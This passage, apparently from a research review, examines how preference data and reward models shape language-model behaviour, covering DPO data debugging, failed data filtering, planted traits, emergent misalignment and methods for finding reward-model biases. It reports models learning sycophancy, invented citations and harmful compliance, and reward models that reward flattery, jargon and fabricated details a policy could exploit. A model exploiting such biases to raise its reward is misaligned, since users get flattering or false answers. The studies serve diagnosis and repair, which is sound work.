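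Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with concept influence, not counting the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. The vector filter also gave the best results on a real SFT dataset of human-written conversations. Qwen2 7B trained on the 5 percent of examples the filter ranked safest followed instructions as well as a model trained on all of them. Training on the full dataset gave an "evil" score of only 2.3 out of 100, so there was little harm to remove, and training on the filtered examples gave a score of 0.8.

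### Predicting what DPO will amplify

If activations carry enough information to rank pairs, a team might be able to predict what a dataset will teach before running DPO. Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, published a method for doing this in June 2026. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B, then grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. One cluster responds to Jewish and Christian texts.

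For each preference pair, they score every feature in a cluster as +1 if it is active only on the chosen response, −1 if it is active only on the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average is the pair's score for that cluster. They also sort the pairs into 512 groups by the features that appear in either response, ignoring which response won, because using the labels would build a difference between chosen and rejected responses into the groups. They compare a cluster's average score inside a group with its average in the rest of the dataset. This subtracts any effect that is present throughout the dataset, such as chosen responses activating more features because they are longer. A result must also have the same sign in both halves of the data.

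A second version of the method starts by selecting the prompts that most strongly activate a cluster of prompt features, such as requests for illicit fiction. It then checks which response features the labels favour for those prompts. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary advice.

To test the predictions, the researchers ran DPO on Dolci, OLMo 3's preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the models before and after DPO and measured how each cluster's activity had changed. Predictions that started from response features accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), and those that started from prompts accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58).

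An R² of 0.9 is high, but the test was fairly easy. The prompts came from the same dataset used to make the predictions, so the result may not hold for prompts from users. A few large, common changes, such as changes in formatting, could also account for much of the fit. The lower figure is more relevant to rare habits that depend on the prompt.

Goodfire's announcement of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the 0.9 figure. Goodfire sells the method as part of Silico, its platform for model developers, so it has a financial interest in how well the predictions appear to work.

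### Biases that the method found but could not remove

The most serious problem found in Dolci was a set of pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, often framed as fiction. DPO on Dolci made Llama 3.1 8B and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, more willing to comply with harmful requests. DPO on the Tülu 3 data had the same effect on Llama 3.1 70B. Ai2 (2026), the institute that released Dolci, writes that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to such pairs, but does not claim that they explain all of it.

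Other findings were narrower. After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics and to add links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive subjects. The model also became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and more willing to write an odd genre of crude fan fiction. The change on physics questions would not have shown up in standard sycophancy tests, where DPO barely changed the model's overall score.

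Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop DPO from teaching these habits. They filtered the data, steered the model during training, and used reward shaping, which subtracts a multiple of a concept's score from the reward:

new reward = r − λ·s

Here, s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For each of the four habits, even the best method only partly reduced the increase. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

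The fan fiction suggests one reason. The researchers removed matching examples from the preference data, but DPO still increased the habit. They found many more similar examples in OLMo's SFT data, and suspect that SFT had already taught the habit and that other preference pairs on related subjects strengthened it. If so, the DPO pairs that most resembled the habit were only one of its causes.

General sycophancy was hard to remove for a similar reason. The SFT model already scored high on it, much as Yang and colleagues found in other open models. Reward shaping brought the DPO model's sycophancy back to roughly the SFT level, and a very large penalty lowered the model's accuracy without reducing sycophancy further.

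Reward shaping worked better on harmful requests. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the most consistent way to make models refuse them more often without also refusing more harmless ones. As with any penalty added to training, this success doesn't show where the harmful compliance came from.

The researchers also planted traits whose source they knew. In one test, they rewrote the responses to 5 percent of the SFT prompts to mention goblins repeatedly, so that the model would already have a habit for DPO to amplify. For 5 percent of the DPO prompts, they wrote new pairs in which the chosen response mentioned goblins and the rejected one answered normally. The resulting model brought up goblins in about half its responses. Reward shaping, steering and other changes to DPO greatly reduced this.

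As the paper describes it, the goblin test mainly shows whether the method can fix a planted problem, though Goodfire also presents it as evidence that the method can find one. The researchers already knew which trait they had planted, and they built the direction for detecting it from separate examples written to show that trait. A stronger test of discovery would have one team plant a trait and another team search for it.

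### When removing the data changes nothing

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee report that removing the apparently responsible examples often has no special effect. They studied SFT, not preference training. They trained a small set of LoRA weights on top of the mid-trained OLMo 3 7B, using 25,000 examples, about 1 percent of the Think version's SFT data.

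They picked seven habits that were more common after this training:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each habit, they ranked the training examples with an influence function, a probe, a language-model judge and an activation score modelled on Goodfire's. They removed the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random. Removing the top-ranked examples did no better than random removal for most habits, the exception being refusal.

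Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples, or about 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing 2,500 highly ranked examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. The judge's prompt told it to look for indirect signs, such as deference to the user, and to ignore the topic, so a highly ranked example didn't have to contain the phrase. It would have been useful to delete those 50 examples directly.

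Rosser and Lee ran a more direct test with bold text. They deleted every bold marker from the training data and retrained the model, which used bold in about as many responses as before.

To check that their methods could work, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

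| Method for choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation score | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The methods can therefore find examples that matter when half the data comes from one bad source. The table also shows that the influence function found slightly more of the risky examples than the activation score did, but removing the examples it chose left twice as many misaligned responses. Some risky examples evidently had more effect than others, so counting how many a method finds is a poor substitute for testing the retrained model.

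### Habits that arrive as a bundle

Rosser and Lee next trained the model only on coding problems, and separately only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the habits appeared anyway, including liberal answers and presenting both sides. Bold text and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal didn't increase. Refusal returned when they added to the coding data the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25 percent for refusal. They therefore showed that removing these examples weakens refusal and that adding them can produce it.

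They suspect that the other habits were already present after mid-training, as parts of one or more assistant characters. On this view, SFT on almost any assistant data shifts the model toward such a character and brings out all of its habits. Removing examples of one habit has little effect because the remaining examples still bring out the character.

Several results support this. OLMo 3's mid-training text includes instructions and reasoning, some of it from the same source as the later SFT data. After mid-training, the model gives usable assistant answers only 14.5 percent of the time. But when the researchers started its answer with "Okay,", it moved closer to the SFT model on most habits, and on some the gap disappeared. The gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the same three habits the model had learned less well from coding data.

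Validating feelings doesn't fully fit this explanation. In another test, the researchers cut off the published Think SFT model's answers just before a habit appeared and had each model continue them. The results suggested that SFT had taught the model both to refuse and to validate feelings, yet filtering worked only for refusal. The researchers also repeated the experiment from a checkpoint taken before mid-training. That checkpoint almost never gives usable assistant answers, but after longer training it had mostly the same habits, and filtering was only somewhat more effective, so mid-training can't be the whole explanation.

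Rosser and Lee's other suggestion is that SFT does teach the habits, but through weak signals spread across nearly all the examples. Coding answers could carry these signals if the models that wrote them had the same habits, much as neutral-looking preference pairs can pass on sycophancy. An earlier study, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), also found that no small subset of examples was critical for learning a concept.

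Researchers can't tell from a failed removal which of these explanations is right. If two sets of examples can each produce a habit, removing either one may change nothing, even though both contributed. To test the explanations, researchers could have a model with different habits write the coding answers, then repeat SFT with those answers. If SFT only brings out an existing character, the original habits should still appear. If the model learns its habits from the answers, it should pick up the habits of the model that wrote them.

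### Why filtering worked for one study and not the other

A likely reason for the difference is that DPO learns from the contrast within pairs, as Bhatia and colleagues' experiments suggested, so a behaviour can depend on a fairly small set of pairs whose responses differ in the relevant way. In SFT, every example that presents both sides of a question makes the model more likely to do so, and the same example may show several other habits too. The share of data removed doesn't explain the difference, since Xiao and Aranguri removed 8 percent and Rosser and Lee removed 10 and 25 percent.

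Experiments with formatting partly support this. In Bhalla and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 8B, leaving formatting tokens out of the DPO training brought the use of bold text, tables and similar formatting most of the way back to the SFT model's rate. Rosser and Lee deleted bold markers from the SFT data, but this had no effect. However, the DPO experiment only had to undo an increase that happened during DPO, and it didn't remove the formatting that the SFT model already used. Targeting one kind of formatting also reduced the others, so these habits are somewhat linked in DPO as well.

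The behaviours also differed. Xiao and Aranguri chose prompts on which the SFT model showed no harmful compliance, while Rosser and Lee's starting model could already produce many of the habits they studied. The one habit that Rosser and Lee could filter was refusal, which Xiao and Aranguri's pairs also rewarded or penalised. Xiao and Aranguri's success may therefore be due as much to the choice of behaviour as to DPO. Filtering a broad habit, such as presenting both sides, out of a preference dataset would help to show which matters more.

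Finally, Rosser and Lee's training run was small. Their SFT model gave usable assistant answers 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published OLMo 3 Think SFT model. Models that scored lower on a habit often scored lower as assistants too, so some changes in a habit may only reflect how well the model learned to answer questions. In one case, removing examples that a probe had linked to ethical frameworks seemed to work, but the resulting model resembled the mid-training checkpoint on every other habit. A full SFT run might strengthen the effect of the examples responsible for a habit, or it might include so many similar examples that filtering works even less well.

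## Testing reward models on chosen and edited text

A reward model is easier to test than a policy. Finding out what a policy has learned requires sampling many answers, and finding out why usually requires retraining. A reward model returns a score for any text, so checking whether it favours flattery can be as simple as comparing its scores for two responses, one with flattery and one without. The test doesn't require reading the preference data or training a policy, and anyone can run it on a reward model with public weights.

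The scores show what a reward model favours but not why. To find the source of the preference, researchers have to compare reward models that differ in their training data or base model.

### Five edits

A counterfactual edit changes one property of a response while keeping the rest as similar as possible. An investigator could take the response that corrects the Great Wall myth, add a sentence praising the user's topic, and score both versions with the reward model. If adding praise raises the average score across many prompts, the reward model favours praise.

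Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five edits of this kind:

- making a response longer without adding much information
- turning prose into a list
- replacing plain words with technical ones
- agreeing with the user and praising them
- replacing a few specific claims with many vague ones

GPT-4o wrote the edits for 100 questions per property, and three people judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority vote with the scores of four reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Skywork collection, a mixture of preference datasets used to train many open reward models.

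For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, and they chose the jargon-filled and vague versions far more often than people did. Both the models and people nearly always preferred lists, and they disagreed on only about 15 percent of those pairs. Disagreement averaged 39.4 percent across the five properties.

Comparing how often reward models and people choose the edited response is a better test of bias than counting their disagreements. In the sycophancy results, the two disagreed on 40.6 percent of pairs, yet the reward models chose the flattering response slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. If people split evenly for reasons a model can't predict, the model will disagree with them on about half the pairs even if it has no bias. The clearest bias toward flattery was in three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro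 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which chose the flattering response 75 to 85 percent of the time.

### When an edit changes two properties

A language model that is asked to change one property of a text often changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* by adding typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite these reviews to begin with a consonant, and the other reviews to begin with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. A reward model scored one review −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by two points, even though the first letter should make no difference.

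Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changes the rewritten review back so that it begins with a vowel again, and the researchers compare the two rewrites:

effect of the vowel = reward(second rewrite) − reward(first rewrite)

Neither rewrite has typos and both score −5.6, so the apparent effect disappears. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from comparing two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added. The estimate from single rewrites grew more negative with each increase in typos. So did the reward gap, which is the average reward of reviews that began with a vowel minus the average reward of the others.

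Longer responses in a dataset often differ from shorter ones in other ways, such as how complete they are, so the reward gap between them includes the effects of those differences as well as length. With double rewriting, the effect of length was much smaller in every real reward model tested. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length biases may be mainly an artefact of comparing longer and shorter responses directly. One of the models, from the company NCSOFT, was designed to fix several biases in an earlier model, including length bias. Its improvement on length also looked smaller with double rewriting.

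The method assumes that side effects are equally likely in both directions, and that they add the same amount to the reward whatever else the response contains. Corrected typos fit these assumptions fairly well, but flattery about a false belief does not. If GPT-4o removes the flattery from an answer that accepts the Great Wall myth, it may also correct the myth, and when it restores the flattery, it may remove the correction. The two rewrites would then differ in accuracy as well as flattery, and further rewriting wouldn't separate the two effects. The investigator would need a response that praises the user and still corrects the mistake.

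Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting for their five edits, so routine corrections probably don't explain their results.

Comparing responses that differ mainly in one feature can miss a bias that appears in ordinary text. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether reward models favoured responses containing the keyword "AI". GPT-4.1-mini answered 1,000 prompts with and without the keyword, keeping the content similar. One reward model gave average scores of 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it, and preferred the response with the keyword in 76.9 percent of pairs. Four reward models from other developers showed no such preference. The researchers then used those four for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. All four gave higher average scores to the responses with the keyword. The keyword may have occurred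 alongside other qualities that these reward models favoured. If so, selecting for reward would make the keyword more common even though it doesn't raise the score by itself.

### Matching skews in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues next looked for the five properties in a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair contained a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5 percent of the time, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. The reward models could have learned both preferences from these labels.

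The researchers also measured how strongly each property correlated with choices between the edited responses. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The researchers conclude that reward models turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences.

That is plausible for lists, but less certain for jargon. A 54.4 percent preference is barely above chance, yet the reward models favored jargon much more than people did. Fitting may have magnified the slight skew, or the preference may have come partly from the base models. Researchers could test this by balancing the jargon in the training pairs and retraining.

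The researchers instead tested a way to repair the reward models. They selected training pairs in which neither response had the property and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these edited pairs and some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, the voting website that later became LMArena.

| Property | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
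|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The repair worked where the reward models had rewarded a property much more than people did. It overcorrected for lists and sycophancy, which the models had not over-rewarded in the first place. This isn't surprising, since the property appeared only in the rejected response of each new pair, which teaches a reward model to penalise it everywhere. Adding some pairs in which the better response has the property might prevent this.

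As with other added penalties, the repair's success doesn't show whether the preference for jargon came from the labels or the base model.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All five properties were known problems before the study began. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) introduces an automated search for unknown ones. The paper defines a bias as a property that raises the reward on average but makes an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to choose the response.

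The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for help with Python code. Six open models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then compares several answers to the same prompt and suggests properties that might explain the scores. The researchers reverse the scores before showing them to the language model, so the answers that scored well are presented as bad. This encourages the language model to look for flaws those answers have in common.

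Another language model adds each suggested property to a batch of answers, and the reward model and the judge compare the edited versions with the originals. The search keeps the properties that come closest to being favored by the reward model and disfavored by the judge, generates variations on them, and tests those. After five rounds, three rewriting models from different companies repeat the edits on new prompts.

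Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases from seven of 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest finding was that the reward model often gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words. The search arrived at this by way of a typo in a single answer about politics:

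| Property tested | Average change in reward | How often the judge chose the edited response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two properties lowered the reward, so a search that tested each suggestion only once would have missed this bias. The bias also appeared in many other conversational topics, though not all.

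The search also suggested that, when users asked about events that never happened, the reward model favoured quotations from named officials, even without a source. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper printed a correction. The original response says that it can't provide this information, and the edited one adds an invented denial from the editor. The researchers suspected a broader bias, so they tested responses with specific, subtly false details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the edited response only 15.6 percent of the time. A policy trained against this reward model could learn to invent details.

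These tests mostly compared an edited response with the original, not with a second rewrite, because this cost less. They are therefore open to the problem that *RATE* identified. Asking for minimal edits and using three rewriters reduces the risk, but in several published examples the original is a one-line refusal, and almost any extra sentence might have raised its score. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence would be a useful control. The finding about spaces is safer because that edit adds no content.

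The researchers also checked how well the first step could detect biases they had planted. They chose three properties that a simple program can recognise: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. They raised the reward for responses with one of these properties in one copy of the reward model, lowered it in a second copy that stood in for the judge, and added random noise to both. The language model could still suggest the right property when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. It succeeded most often when many responses had the property and many lacked it. The success rates are imprecise because each condition had only 10 trials.

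A property that appears in none of the sampled answers, such as triple spacing, can only turn up later, through variation. The absence of triple spacing also limits its practical importance, because optimisation can hardly amplify something the policy almost never writes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might not learn some of the biases they found.

### Writing out a reward model's criteria

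Edits test one property at a time. ARGO, a method from OpenAI, instead tries to summarise everything a reward model looks for in a written rubric, or marking scheme. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe how it works. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and an AI judge uses each one to compare pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics that minimise

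average KL(reward model's preference ‖ judge's preference)

Here, each preference is the probability that one response beats the other. The language model's input also includes which earlier attempts worked. Inverse Constitutional AI has a similar aim, but it explains annotators' choices, while ARGO explains the scores of a reward model trained on those choices.

OpenAI applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users' model put concrete deliverables above accuracy and described them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and confirming their view in a confident tone. The experts' rubric favoured short, direct answers and penalised invented details. The two groups saw different prompts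 and responses, so their preferences alone don't explain the difference between the rubrics.

A third reward model compared web pages by appearance. Its rubric ranked layout and typography above whether the page worked, and in one example the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons.

For the ordinary users' data, a judge using the final rubrics agreed with held-out labels about 76 percent of the time when ARGO trained on the reward model's scores, and 64 percent when it trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because a reward model smooths out inconsistent human choices. They don't report how often the judge would have agreed without a rubric. This baseline matters because GPT-4o predicted most of AlpacaEval's labels without being given any principles.

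A rubric can also name a property that only correlates with the one the reward model scores. For example, it might name confidence when the model is scoring completeness. ARGO has no step that would detect this error.

### Checking explanations in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read two responses and describe specific behaviours that might have earned one of them the higher score. To test each explanation, another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the reward and the second should lower it.

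The researchers first train the explainer on examples written by GPT-4o. It then generates several explanations for each pair, which the researchers sort by whether both edits had the expected effect. They then train the explainer with DPO, using the successful explanations as chosen responses and an equal number of unsuccessful ones as rejected responses. Afterward, the explainer can describe a new pair without running any edits.

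The researchers tested three explainers on each of three reward models. Both edits worked for 38 to 48 percent of the explanations, compared with 35 to 38 percent of those from GPT-4o. If each edit raised or lowered the reward at random, both would work about a quarter of the time. The training helps, but more than half the explanations still fail the test, so a team should check each one before relying on it.

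One published example shows why editing in both directions is useful. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response rambles about wings without clearly saying that cattle can't fly. The proposed explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer the question before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raises the score from 0.30 to 3.03, but this edit both supplies the missing answer and puts it first. The edit to the better response changes only the answer's position, moving it from the beginning to the end, and lowers the score from 7.06 to 5.75. Putting the answer first therefore seems to raise the score, though probably by less than the first edit suggests.

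From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible biases, including padding, repeating the user's own details back to them, and adding precise but unsupported confidence levels. The researchers wrote these patterns into rejected responses and fine-tuned three reward models on the new pairs. As a control, they fine-tuned copies of the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

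| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, based on Llama 3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2, based on Qwen3 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The scores are from RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks can fool a reward model. Targeted data gave the best result each time, but ordinary data also produced more than half of each improvement. Without ordinary data as a control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from finding the right biases. On the benchmark's sycophancy questions, the Skywork model's score fell slightly with the targeted data, from 79.5 to 77.1.

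### Scoring every one-word answer

The methods so far depend on language models to suggest or write the text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this by having each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for reward models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3.

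In tests, ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters produced widely varying rankings, even when the models came from the same developer. The models also tended to overvalue common tokens. When the question was about the greatest thing, scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones. This pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

Some of the lowest scores went to violent words and slurs, but the researchers also found systematically low scores for references to groups such as gay people, Black people and Jews. They suggest this could be a side effect of training models to be harmless. For instance, if a group's name appears mostly in hateful responses that raters rejected, a reward model can fit the labels partly by penalising the name. It might then give low scores to harmless answers that mention the group.

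One comparison suggested that the base model is another source of bias. A developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how much their rankings differed.

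### Values inherited from the base model

In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined this difference more systematically, using 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The researchers used ten reward models to rank the words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking about the best thing and half about the worst.

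The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive prompts than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. Both differences reversed for the negative prompts, which is evidence that the models weren't simply giving certain words higher scores regardless of the prompt. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

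These reward models also differed in size and training, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the base model. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves, measuring the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B each gave to 82 of the words as answers. The pattern appeared in the instruction-tuned versions of both models and also in the pretrained versions, which had not been trained on any preference data.

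They also asked which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. As in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as an implicit reward. The raw ratio is often largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated this for 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pairing, and the difference generally grew with model size.

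### How much preference data the difference survives

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. Any difference between the resulting reward models must therefore come from the starting models, although these differ in size, architecture and instruction tuning as well as pretraining text.

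With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference between the two reward models narrowed until about a third of the way through training but never disappeared. The researchers then trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data had little effect, but more pairs reduced the difference, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it.

Reward models based on Qwen favoured communion even more than those based on Gemma, and they still differed from both the Gemma and Llama models after training on 100,000 preference pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

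The researchers trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), so full fine-tuning might remove the difference with less data. They also tested mostly one-word answers to unusual questions. A reward model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" won't necessarily favour advice about independence over advice about relationships, and the researchers didn't train policies to test this.

Still, the result gives teams a reason to check the base model when they investigate a reward model's bias. A preference that seems to come from raters could already have been in the base model, as with stereotypes learned in pretraining. A team can test this by training a second reward model on the same preference pairs, starting from a different base model. If the bias changes, the original base model contributed to it; otherwise, the pairs are the more likely source.

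### Learning who wrote the response

A reward model can also learn facts about a dataset that have nothing to do with quality. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these by comparing how well reward models handled the same pair with and without training on it. They trained 25 reward models from Llama 3.2 1B on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with English conversations from Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from the other five. The measure is

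memorisation = average P(chosen wins) when trained on the pair − average P(chosen wins) when not

Suppose the reward models give a chosen response a 90 percent chance of winning if they trained on the pair, but only 40 percent if they didn't. The pair's memorisation score is the difference, 0.5. The pair breaks a general rule that the models learned from other pairs, so they can only get it right by memorising it. Pairs like this help to reveal those rules.

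To find out what such pairs had in common, the researchers labelled the responses for 84 properties, added the datasets' own records, and trained a small network to predict the scores from this information. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, the strongest predictor was which model wrote a response. The reward models were never given the names of these language models, but evidently detected their styles. The reward models did poorly on pairs in which a usually favoured language model had lost if they had not seen those pairs in training, and much better if they had.

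This shortcut works fairly well on PRISM, because people preferred some of the 21 models to others. It is less useful in reinforcement learning, where one policy writes all the responses the reward model compares. Accuracy dropped when the same model had written both responses in a pair. A reward model could therefore score well on held-out PRISM pairs and still be a poor guide for training. The same risk applies to the OLMo 3 pairs in which the larger Qwen model always wrote the chosen response. For this reason, Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on responses from language models that are not in the training data.

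In Community Alignment, one model writes all the responses in a comparison, so reward models can't use this shortcut. They did unusually badly on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers conclude that the reward models had memorised traits of that round. But these participants may have had different preferences from the rest, which the reward models couldn't have learned without training on their choices.

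The study also found more familiar rules. On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer responses and those that complied with the request, and they had to memorise the cases in which a short answer or a refusal had won. They also had to memorise cases in which the winning response adopted the user's framing without question, which means they didn't favour this kind of agreement by default, unlike OpenAI's reward model for ordinary users.

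The researchers were surprised that the reward models memorised many pairs in which people had strongly preferred one response, since these should be the easiest to learn from general rules. The training method may partly explain this in PRISM, because it gave the reward models the strength of each preference. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the researchers estimated the strength of each preference afterwards from other people's ratings.

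All of these findings are associations, and the estimates for unseen pairs are noisy because each comes from only five models. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions. Researchers could test the authorship shortcut directly by having one language model rewrite every PRISM response in its own style, keeping the labels, and retraining the reward models. If this improved accuracy on pairs from a single author, it would show that the differences in style had been lowering that accuracy.

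## Looking inside the reward model

Scoring edited text shows which properties raise a reward, but someone first has to think of each property or run a search to find it. Another approach is to examine the reward model's internal computation to see what makes up its score. Most of this computation is hard to interpret, but the last step is simple. The model multiplies each number in its final activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An investigator can therefore split any score into parts that add up to it exactly, but it is hard to find parts that are meaningful.

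### Splitting a score into contributions

Let h be the final activation at the last token of the response, and w the weights of the layer that outputs the reward. Then

r = w·h + b

where b is a constant. A sparse autoencoder rewrites h as a sum of dictionary directions d_i, each multiplied by that feature's activation f_i:

h = Σ f_i·d_i + c + e

Here c is a fixed vector and e is the error, the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Putting the second equation into the first gives

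r = Σ f_i·(w·d_i) + w·e + constant

Each feature contributes its activation times its weight, w·d_i, to the reward. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, builds a software library around this decomposition and notes that the weights don't depend on any particular text. A researcher can therefore list the features a reward model favours most before scoring any responses.

Suppose a reward model scores the two Great Wall responses, and only three features are active. All the numbers are invented.

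| Feature | Weight | Flattering response: activation | Contribution | Correcting response: activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Corrects a false belief | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Vivid prose | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Error term | | | −0.1 | | 0.1 |
| Total reward | | | 1.8 | | 1.4 |

The flattering response leads by 0.4 points, which gives it a 60 percent chance of winning. If the weight on praise were zero, it would score 0.3 against the other response's 1.2 and its chance would fall to 29 percent, so the praise feature decides the ranking.

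The errors in this example are small. Training an autoencoder keeps e small overall, but it doesn't specifically limit the part of e that lies along w, which is the only part that affects the reward. If the errors had favoured the correcting response by more than 0.6 points, the features alone would have implied the wrong winner. Like a test on edited text, the split doesn't explain why the reward model favours praise.

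### When a large contribution has little effect

The same algebra gives each layer's direct contribution to the reward. Each layer adds its output to a running total that becomes h, so its contribution is the dot product of w and that output. Nadaf calculated these contributions for two reward models with 8 billion parameters, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each, then used activation patching between the preferred and rejected responses to measure how much each part of the model changed the reward.

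The two measures didn't agree. Their average rank correlation was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, a reward model described below. An early layer may contribute almost nothing directly but supply information that later layers turn into reward. Other routes through the network can also hide the effect of a swap.

This is a serious problem when reading contributions from the middle of a network. In the Skywork model, the gap between the two responses reached half its final size only about 90 percent of the way through the layers. The problem is less serious for features of the final activation, because only a rescaling step and the weighted sum come after it.

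### Features in an early preference model

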